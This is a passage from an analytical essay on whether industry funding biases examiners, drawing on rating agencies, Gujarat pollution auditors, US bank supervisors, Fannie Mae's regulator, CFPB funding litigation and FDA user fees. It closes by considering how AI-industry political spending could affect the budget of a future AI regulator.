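Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found more mixed results when they compared Egan-Jones's investor-paid corporate bond ratings with those of agencies paid by issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and similarly or less accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the differences between them must come from something else, perhaps their methods or staff. Egan-Jones did update its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

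Investors also have their own interests. On the loans that Herpfer and Maturana studied, a downgrade raises the interest the lender receives. If lenders paid the agency, they might press it to downgrade borrowers too soon. But an investor who already owns a bond may prefer to avoid a downgrade that would lower the bond's price.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for ratings and that agencies inflate them in response, but he denies that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency with no reason to flatter issuers may still have little reason to do the expensive work of getting a rating right. Lucas thinks revenue from investors might give agencies a reason to do that work. Investor-pays would then be worth trying both to reward the effort and to remove the pressure to inflate ratings.

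### Private ratings for insurers

That argument assumes that investors want accurate ratings. American life insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, which are loans that investment firms make directly to companies and rarely trade. Many of these loans have private ratings, which the rating agency shows to the insurer and its regulators but does not publish. Like banks, insurers can usually hold less capital against a loan with a better rating, so they can gain from a rating that is too high.

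In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, warned that insurers were shopping among small rating agencies much as banks had done before 2008. American state insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), already had some evidence of a problem. NAIC staff had compared private ratings with their own assessments of the same securities and found that the private ones were more than two notches higher on average.

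The comparison covered only securities that the staff had also assessed, and the staff may have been too strict. Defenders of private ratings say that the agencies see confidential information and contract terms that justify the higher grades. This is essentially the benign explanation of S&P's switch in 1974. Default records could test it in the same way, but many of the loans are too recent to have them. Since January 2026, the NAIC's staff have been able to challenge a private rating that differs from their own assessment by at least three notches.

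Making insurers pay for these ratings would not help much, because borrowers and insurers both want high ratings. Policyholders depend on the insurer staying solvent, but they do not choose the agency or see the rating.

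## Which part of a funding arrangement biases the examiner?

The FDA and the rating agencies differ on several of the five features at once, so comparing them can't show which feature causes the harm. Better evidence comes from studies of pollution auditors in India who worked under two arrangements at the same time, and of pairs of American bank supervisors who judged the same bank.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

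In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a licensed private auditor and paid it directly. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could close the factory or have its electricity cut off.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and it could lose its licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that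 price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment they ran with the regulator over the audit years 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new arrangement with four parts.

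1. A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever it reported. In the first year this was 45,000 rupees, about $900.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

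The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check how honest ordinary audits were.

In ordinary audits, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. For airborne particles, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' particle readings clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

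Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some auditors still understated pollution. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them by the draw than at plants that had hired them. The smaller set of readings that the colleges checked shows a similar gap within firms, but the gap is not statistically reliable.

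Plants under the new arrangement also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The experimenters belong to J-PAL, a research network. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

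Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because they made an honest audit riskiest for the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely took severe action against a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases.

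### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone.

If a plant could still choose its auditor, a fixed fee would not stop it from choosing a lenient one, and the business that a reputation for leniency brings could outweigh the auditor's risk of being caught in an occasional check. If the auditor were assigned at random but nobody checked the work, the plant could offer a bribe, or the auditor could keep the fee and invent the numbers. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant would have a reason to skip the measurements.

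Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. However, the auditors also received a new allocation of plants at the start of that year, and eligibility for the bonus was not randomly assigned.

Higher pay alone is a poor explanation, because it made honest work affordable but auditors still needed another reason to do it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. An auditor who had been inventing numbers would, on average, have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent them, at least until getting caught.

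### Who paid for the audits?

In the comparison group, each plant paid its own auditor. In the treatment group, the money came from funds the researchers had raised for the study. These plants still had to admit the auditors and face penalties for what they found, but did not choose the auditor, negotiate the fee or pay it.

The Gujarat experiment only partly supports the case for a pooled fund, in which industry makes compulsory payments and a third party assigns examiners and pays them from the fund. In Gujarat, a third party assigned auditors and paid them from a common pool, but industry was not required to contribute. Auditors became much more honest once plants no longer chose or paid them, but the experiment did not test whether they would have been equally honest if the plants had funded the pool.

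There is good reason to expect a similar result, because an auditor who gets the same fee from the shared fund whatever it reports gains nothing by pleasing a particular plant, even one that paid into the fund. But the plants together might press for a smaller fund or fewer checks, and an experiment funded from other sources could not test for that.

Gujarat later adopted a version in which industry does pay. According to J-PAL, since 2015 software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee for the audit. This would be a better test of industry funding without industry choice, but J-PAL reports results only for the original experiment. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced independent on-site checks, one of the experiment's main safeguards.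 Its officials reviewed the audit reports themselves. If false reports have returned, the missing checks could therefore be the cause, rather than the plants' money.

India's national government has since copied part of the design. Its Environment Audit Rules of 2025 bar auditors from having financial ties to the projects they audit. They also require auditors to be assigned at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

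### Supervisors that banks could leave

Public agencies can also compete for the firms they regulate. An American bank chooses its main supervisor when it chooses its charter, or operating licence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with national charters. A state-chartered bank answers to the state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011, savings banks that specialised in home loans, known as thrifts, could answer to another federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

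Banks do switch charters. JPMorgan Chase's main bank moved from a national to a state charter and back within about fifteen years, according to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013). The paper also cites a 1974 warning by Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the agencies were engaged in a "competition for laxity".

The OCC and the OTS depended on fees from the banks they supervised, and bigger banks paid more. Losing a large bank would therefore reduce their income, much as losing a large client would reduce a rating agency's. The OTS was especially exposed because a few big thrifts made up much of its business. The largest, Washington Mutual, had about $300 billion in assets. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC reported in 2010 that it had supplied as much as 15% of the agency's fee income between 2003 and 2008.

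The Senate subcommittee that investigated the rating agencies also examined Washington Mutual. It found that OTS examiners had repeatedly identified serious weaknesses in the bank's lending, but OTS had not forced the bank to correct them. In an internal email, the OTS director called the bank's chief executive his largest constituent by assets. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues note that the failure would have used up the federal deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan had not bought the bank's assets.

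Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. The Washington Post reported in 2008 that the OTS had presented itself to Countrywide as a less antagonistic regulator. This shows a firm shopping for a supervisor and a supervisor competing for its business. It is weak evidence of how the switch affected the bank's conduct, because Countrywide had already made many of its worst loans. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

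Both cases became famous because the banks got into trouble. Other supervisors also missed the crisis, including some that did not depend on fees from the banks they examined, so the OTS might have been slow to act even with a secure income. To find out whether fees matter, researchers have to compare banks that pay different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk.

Kisin and Manela's working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) used the fee schedules to separate the effect of fees from the effect of bank size. The fee per dollar of assets changes at set thresholds, so fees do not simply follow size. They found that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid them more. All of these banks could have switched supervisors, so the result doesn't show how fees would affect a supervisor that banks could not leave.

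Such supervisors exist in many countries and would make a useful comparison. *Who pays for banking supervision?* examined 90 bank supervisors around the world and found that central banks were more likely to use public money, while separate supervisory agencies were more likely to charge banks a levy. But it aimed to explain why countries chose each kind of funding, and a count of who uses levies can't show whether levies make supervisors lenient.

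### Two examiners for the same bank

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated at most state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size, to spare banks from two examinations in one year. Both apply the same rules. The rotation gave Agarwal and colleagues an unusually good comparison, because neither banks nor examiners could choose who would examine a bank when it was in trouble.

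At the end of each visit, the examiner grades the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The grade affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches. Using examinations from 1996 to 2010, the researchers found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. The gap was widest in the grade for management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

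The difference affected what banks did. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital against losses. Some began tidying up their accounts shortly before the federal examiners were due. If this made them look healthier than they were, the true gap between the two sets of examiners was even wider.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and those failures cost more to clean up, which suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. This comparison is not conclusive, because a weak local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks. The evidence from individual banks is more persuasive. A bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if the state examiner had been much more generous to it than the federal examiner.

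Agarwal and colleagues traced state examiners' leniency mostly to causes other than fees, although the pattern is what one would expect if fees were responsible. State banking departments generally charge banks for supervision and lose the income if a bank switches to a national charter, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge state banks for examinations. In the study, local unemployment mattered most, which suggests that state officials were reluctant to restrain banks when local businesses needed credit. Shortages of money and trained staff also mattered. The study found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

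State and federal examiners differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of fees. The comparison does show that examiners can read the same rules very differently, and that an agency may protect an industry because of the jobs it supports, even without a financial reason to do so. The rotation also applied mainly to smaller banks that had recently received one of the two best grades, so the result may not apply to giants such as Washington Mutual.

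### Paying for a correct verdict

Most of these cases concern an examiner's reasons to be lenient. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, by the economists Anil Kashyap and Natalia Kovrijnykh, instead examines how to pay a rating agency so that it works hard when nobody else can see its effort. In their model, more effort can produce a more accurate rating, which investors use to decide whether to finance a firm. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also ask whether it matters if the firm, the investors or a planner acting for society orders the rating.

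A simplified version of the problem shows why a fixed fee is not enough. Suppose that a careful study costs the agency *c* and raises the chance that events will bear out its rating from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If the agency earns a bonus *b* whenever events bear out the rating, it will do the study only if

*b* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ≥ *c*.

If the study costs the agency $100,000 and raises its chance of being right from 85% to 95%, the bonus for being right has to be at least $1 million to cover that cost. Without a bonus, the agency gains nothing by doing the study, whether its fixed fee comes from issuers, investors or taxpayers. An examiner's income should therefore not depend on which verdict it gives, but it may need to depend on whether the verdict was correct.

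With a $1 million bonus, the careful agency collects $950,000 on average for a study that cost it $100,000. Society loses only the $100,000, because the rest passes from one party to another. But whoever pays the bonus loses the full amount, and so may prefer a less careful rating. This is one reason to doubt that issuers or investors would buy as much accuracy as the public needs.

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, and both arrangements produce more errors than is socially optimal. Investors also order ratings too often. Investor-pays is therefore more accurate in the model but not ideal, which fits the mixed record of the agencies that investors pay.

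The model also predicts that agencies will be slow to admit mistakes, because the payments that encourage careful work at the start can discourage them from revising the rating later. A slow downgrade is therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. Favouritism still seems the better explanation for the company loans described earlier, where agencies were slowest to downgrade when doing so would cost the borrower most.

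Accuracy bonuses work best when someone can soon find out whether the examiner was right. In Gujarat, the typical repeat measurement came about ten days after the audit. Highly rated bonds may take years to default, and few ever do. If careful work raised the chance of being right only from 99% to 99.5%, the bonus in the example would have to be $20 million. An alternative is to pay for work that others can check, for example by repeating a sample of the agency's calculations. Such checks can catch an agency that skipped the work, but they are less useful for catching a wrong assumption that everybody shares.

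### Ranking the five features

The table orders the features by how well the evidence shows that each one biases decisions.

| Feature | Evidence that it biases decisions | FDA | Rating agencies before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether income depends on the verdict | Strong | Hardly at all | Yes, for each deal and for future business |
| Who chooses the examiner | Strong, but mostly in combination with the first feature | Companies have no choice | Issuers choose |
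| What terms come with the money | Moderate for deadlines, weak for other terms | Deadlines, expiry and negotiated goals | The issuer's timetable |
| Who sets the amount | Suggestive, mainly where examiners had too little money | Congress, after talks with industry | The agency, sometimes in talks with the issuer |
| Who pays | Suspected, but nobody has isolated it | Mostly drug companies | Issuers |

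The best evidence on the first feature comes from comparisons where firms could always choose their examiner and only the amount of money at stake varied. In the Indian study of rating agencies, clients that bought more consulting got more generous ratings. Kisin and Manela's result for banks supports the same conclusion. In both cases, the examiner stood to lose more by offending a client that paid more.

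Choice is harder to separate from income, because a firm's freedom to leave puts the examiner's future income at risk. The researchers in Gujarat removed both at once. A cleaner experiment would guarantee the auditor's fee in advance but let the plant choose the auditor. The rating agencies came close to trying this in 2008, when they agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. But the market for new mortgage securities had largely collapsed by then, leaving researchers little to study.

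The evidence on funding terms comes mostly from the FDA's deadlines, which changed the timing of approvals and may have made some approvals less safe. Researchers have not measured how the renewal talks affect the agency's general standards.

A regulator can also have too little money to do its job. Auditors in Gujarat charged too little to cover the cost of their measurements, and state bank supervisors with fewer resources were more lenient. Letting industry keep a regulator's budget small may therefore be as dangerous as letting industry fund it. Neither case shows what happens when industry negotiates an adequate budget, as drug companies do with the FDA.

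The source of the money gets the most attention in public debate, but there is the least evidence that it has an effect by itself. When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose, but issuers also became the customers it had to win and keep. In Gujarat, the plants stopped paying their auditors and lost their choice of auditor at the same time. No study described so far covers a change in only the source of the money, with no change in how the examiner is chosen, the examiner's income or the terms of the work. This gap in the research does not show that the source is harmless.

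Industry pays both the FDA and the rating agencies, but payment by industry is the feature with the weakest evidence of bias. Both also face some pressure over timing and the size of their fees, but they do not share the two features with the strongest evidence. The failure of the rating agencies is therefore a poor argument that drug company fees buy individual approvals, and a much better argument against letting any firm choose among examiners who need its repeat business. For the same reason, the FDA's record gives little reason to trust a market of competing private examiners, even if a government agency licenses them.

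A good funding arrangement does not guarantee a good examination. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of American audit systems, lists five things to get right: the auditor's independence (including how auditors are chosen and paid), the scope of the audit, the auditor's access to information, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. The last mattered a great deal in Gujarat, where honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that had reason to fear the regulator would shut them down.

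## Is a regulator safer when taxpayers fund it?

When taxpayers fund a regulator, no firm pays the people who judge it. Defenders of taxpayer funding add that the regulator then answers to the public, because legislators vote on its budget each year, can question its head in open hearings, and may lose their seats if voters dislike the results. Legislators can also move money to wherever the danger is greatest, whereas the FDA could spend user fees only on certain work.

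This argument assumes that legislators want the regulator to do its job. But regulated companies also lobby legislators, and a committee can punish a regulator for being careful as well as reward it.

### Fannie Mae and its regulator's budget

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that Congress chartered to support home lending, financed a large share of American mortgages. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep them financially sound. OFHEO billed the two companies for its costs, up to the amount that Congress appropriated each year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates* notes that OFHEO therefore used no taxpayer money. American Banker's *Given Opening, Housing Agency Regulator Makes Budget Pitch* describes this arrangement as unusual for a financial regulator.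 OFHEO is a good test of the yearly vote because industry supplied all the money and Congress decided only the amount.

Taxpayers did not bear OFHEO's costs, yet legislators kept its budget small. In the 1990s its director, Aida Alvarez, wanted to add $857,000 to its $15 million budget to pay for experienced analysts and examiners. Congress had balked at her earlier requests. The agency later convinced both Democratic and Republican White Houses that it needed more money, but a House subcommittee kept cutting the White House requests, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Again Cuts Down White House Budget Request*.

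Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to keep OFHEO poorly funded and dependent on yearly approval from Congress, according to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006). They wanted the agency to rely on Fannie Mae for information and expertise until the company was in effect regulating itself. OFHEO had an interest in blaming others for its own weakness, but it also found a January 2000 memo to the chief executive, Franklin Raines, in which a Fannie Mae executive listed "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among the things he wanted.

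Budget delays can hurt a regulator even when nobody is trying to weaken it. In 2003 OFHEO opened a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. Congress had not yet passed a full budget for the next year and was funding the agency through short extensions at the old level. OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, told legislators in January 2004 that the extensions had stopped him from hiring the forensic accountants he needed, according to Government Executive (2004). He said a full-year freeze would force him to scale back oversight.

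According to OFHEO's summary of its findings (2006), Fannie Mae's managers then told lobbyists to seek language in a spending bill that would cut the agency's funding until Falcon was replaced. In September 2004 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved $51.21 million for OFHEO in a bill it also used to press the Bush administration for a new director (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Senate Bill Could Force Administration's Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director*, 2004).

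Senator Kit Bond, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OFHEO's budget, gave a different reason for wanting Falcon removed. His office said that OFHEO's leaders had "abused the public trust". At Bond's request, the housing department's inspector general had investigated them. Staff testified that their superiors had sent a letter criticising Fannie Mae's accounting before the examination was complete, over their objections. OFHEO says that Fannie Mae's lobbyists were behind Bond's request for the investigation.

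Both accounts could be true. Legislators are supposed to discipline officials who misuse their power, and a company under investigation has a strong incentive to complain to them. The public can't easily tell whether a senator is holding a regulator to account or doing a company a favour.

The attempt to starve OFHEO of funding failed. Legislators negotiating the final bill urged the president to replace Falcon and his deputy but gave the agency $59.2 million, a 50% increase, according to National Mortgage News' *Dump OFHEO Officials, Lawmakers Urge*. By then OFHEO had published its first findings against Fannie Mae. It eventually estimated that the company had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion.

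The manipulation dated to at least 1998, five years before the special examination began. A better-funded OFHEO might have caught it sooner, although Fannie Mae's board and outside auditor also failed to stop it.

The White House had proposed letting OFHEO collect its money without a yearly vote by Congress. HUD's *Administrative Provision* argued that this would put the agency on a par with other financial regulators, including the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress didn't have to approve Thrift Supervision's budget, but that agency relied on fees from Washington Mutual, which could have left for another supervisor. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not leave OFHEO, so direct funding would have been less risky for OFHEO. Congress made the change in July 2008, when it replaced OFHEO with a new agency that could bill the companies directly. The government had to take control of both companies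 that September.

### Public money without a yearly vote

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices how banks and lenders treat their customers, gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, rather than from industry fees or yearly appropriations. The bureau's director tells the Fed how much it needs, and the Fed must transfer that amount, up to a legal cap.

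A trade group for payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only through appropriations made by law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2024. It held that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it, so Congress did not have to vote again every year.

But Congress can still change the law. In July 2025 it cut the cap on what the bureau could draw by almost half, from 12% to 6.5% of what the Fed spent on its operations in 2009, adjusted for inflation.

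The next threat came from the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office and had publicly predicted that the bureau could close within months. In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers gave him a reason to stop requesting money from the Fed. The law lets the bureau draw on the Fed's "combined earnings", which the lawyers interpreted as profits, according to Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*. The Fed had been making losses since September 2022, so under this interpretation it had no money to give the bureau.

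On December 30, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant revenue. According to Banking Dive, she noted that the Fed's transfers to the CFPB had continued smoothly even after the Fed's interest costs exceeded its income. She also called the supposed lapse in funding "manufactured", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026), on a law firm's blog, argues that her reading creates a serious problem under the Constitution's rule on appropriations. Even supporters of the bureau might worry about an agency that can draw public money indefinitely without a new vote, but the cap limits how much it can draw, and Congress had just shown that it could lower the cap.

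In January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million for the quarter, a bit more than half of what the bureau used to need, according to The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026). Congress had also lowered the bureau's funding cap to a bit more than half of its old level, so the smaller request may be due as much to Congress as to Vought. The bureau had meanwhile stopped examining banks.

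Two more courts have since rejected the Justice Department's reading. In March, Judge Edward Davila wrote that it would expose the bureau to "intermittent defunding" whenever the Fed's finances worsened. The bureau appealed in May (Kaplinsky 2026, *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision To The Ninth Circuit*). On September 25, a federal court in Oregon ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia. It was the first court to hold that refusing to request the money also violated the Constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* describes the refusal as a policy the administration has suspended.

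For now, the bureau can draw money but has far less than before. It may also lose staff. In June an appeals court declined to immediately approve a plan to lay off around half of the bureau's remaining employees and sent the question back to Judge Jackson, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

The bureau's permanent funding law helped it because states and consumer groups could ask judges to enforce the bureau's entitlement to money. They would have had a much weaker case if the bureau had depended on a yearly appropriation and Congress had provided no money. But a court order to request money does not make the director spend it on examining banks.

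### Officials the president can dismiss

For most of the past century, Congress tried to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss their heads only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1935, but on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled that decision six to three and held that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without such a reason.

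The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, refusing by five votes to four to let Trump remove a Fed governor while her lawsuit continued. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) explains that the exception rests on a long tradition of independent monetary policy. A new regulator of drugs, bonds or AI would have no such tradition.

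According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices warned that the president could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies without cause, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That commission collects fees from the nuclear industry, so its income could remain secure even if the president fired its members for refusing to approve a reactor.

The decision makes regulators more accountable in one sense, because voters choose the president. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and few will know why he dismissed a particular agency head. The decision also gives companies a reason to lobby the president. An industry that once needed to influence a budget committee can instead ask the White House to replace the head of the agency.

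In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that any federal AI regulator would now answer to the White House, and he prefers a standards board outside the government. The president could not dismiss the members of such a board, but somebody would still have to appoint them and pay for the board.

### The FDA's mixed funding

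In *Worst of Both Worlds*, a January 2026 blog post for the Petrie-Flom Center, Danny Finley, then a Harvard law student, argued that an agency with two sources of money is less safe than one that relies on either alone. He thinks the FDA's fees expose it to the drug industry without protecting it from politicians.

Finley cites the approvals of aducanumab and Elevidys as evidence of industry influence. Elevidys is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. It failed to meet the main goal of its late-stage trial, and the FDA's reviewers found no satisfactory evidence that it worked for patients of all ages. A senior official approved it anyway. The FDA later restricted its use and added a warning after two teenagers died of liver failure.

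As evidence of political pressure, Finley notes that the Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in 2025, even though industry was paying almost half of the agency's budget. The FDA also stops collecting user fees when Congress fails to pass a budget and the government shuts down.

The layoffs and shutdowns clearly support his point about politics, but the two approvals are weaker evidence about industry money. The FDA charged no application fee for Elevidys, because drugs for rare diseases are exempt, and families desperate for a treatment can pressure even an agency that takes no fees. Finley also doesn't show that the FDA fared worse than agencies that depend almost entirely on public money. The National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which he mentions, have also been attacked.

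His argument is stronger as a claim about how the two funding sources interact. Two sources protect an agency only if one continues when the other fails. Under the rule known as the trigger, a deep cut in the FDA's public funding would also end its right to collect fees, so a hostile Congress could endanger both at once.

### AI companies and the budget committees

An AI regulator that depended on yearly appropriations would answer to legislators whom the AI industry is already spending heavily to elect or defeat. Much of this money passes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks spent at least about $117 million on the 2026 elections, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

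| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

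Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Sacha Haworth, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Leading the Future says it supports "responsible policies" and a single national framework.

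Many of the 41 winners that Leading the Future backed held safe seats and would have won anyway, so the total makes the group look more powerful than it is. Its spending on them may still matter for a regulator's budget. The legislators who run budget committees tend to be senior, and senior legislators tend to hold safe seats, so a donor can try to earn their gratitude even if its money doesn't affect who wins.

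Suppose an AI regulator needs $200 million a year, of which $50 million pays for the computing power to test new models. A subcommittee could refuse the $50 million without changing any AI law. The regulator would keep all its legal powers but would have to run its tests on the companies' computers or trust the companies' results. Fannie Mae wanted OFHEO to depend on it in much the same way. There is no evidence so far that either network has targeted a regulator's budget. Their public dispute has been over AI laws.

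A cut like this would attract much less attention than an attempt to repeal a law. In the 2026 elections, attention seems to have hurt the industry. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis. Senator Darline Graham lost in heavily Republican South Carolina despite more than $4.1 million from the anti-regulation network.

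Some of the election winners now want to go after the technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising the companies' chief executives a flood of subpoenas. Legislators like him might give an AI regulator more money than it asked for. That is how accountability to voters should work, but the next election could reverse the increase.

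Spending by Public First, which wants stricter rules, does not remove the danger, because one of its main backers is itself a frontier developer. A company can sincerely want stricter rules and still prefer the ones that suit it best. If a regulator's budget depended on a contest between two groups of AI companies, the regulator would have reason to keep at least one of them happy.

### What public funding removes, moves and adds

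A publicly funded examiner does not depend directly on the firms it examines for money. It does not lose a fee when it refuses a product, and its income does not fall when the industry has a bad year. This would be a large improvement for an examiner like the rating agencies, which had to win business from the banks they judged. A compulsory levy could also stop individual firms from withholding money, but the income might still fall in a downturn.

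When taxpayers fund a regulator, bargaining over the amount and its conditions moves to the legislature. Drug companies negotiate with the FDA in private, while Fannie Mae lobbied congressional staff. Patients and other critics of an industry can lobby Congress too, and the final budget is public. But a regulated company usually has more at stake in its regulator's budget than any voter does, so it will follow the details more closely. Legislators can also restrict how the money is spent. In one bill, Senate appropriators reserved 60% of the budget of OFHEO, Fannie Mae's regulator, for audit staff and support, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO Questions Funding Restrictions*. The agency objected that this could make its work harder.

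A yearly appropriation adds the risk that a political dispute unrelated to the regulator will leave it short of money. It also gives politicians regular opportunities to punish the regulator. If each yearly vote carried an independent 10% chance of a damaging cut, the chance of at least one cut over five years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a single vote set all five years' funding and carried the same risk, the chance would be 10%. The real risks are not independent, since a hostile majority may last for several years, but voting less often would still give politicians fewer chances to interfere.

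The former FDA commissioners who said they would rather have had an appropriation than user fees were comparing equal amounts, which Congress rarely guarantees. Replacing industry money with a yearly appropriation could easily make a regulator less independent if firms can't leave it and its income doesn't depend on its decisions. No one has yet proven that industry funding alone causes harm, while Fannie Mae's own documents show that the company used the appropriations process to weaken its regulator. That is only one case, and Fannie Mae had unusual political power, but the largest AI companies may soon have as much.

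## Who pays for oversight of frontier AI now, and who would pay under current proposals?

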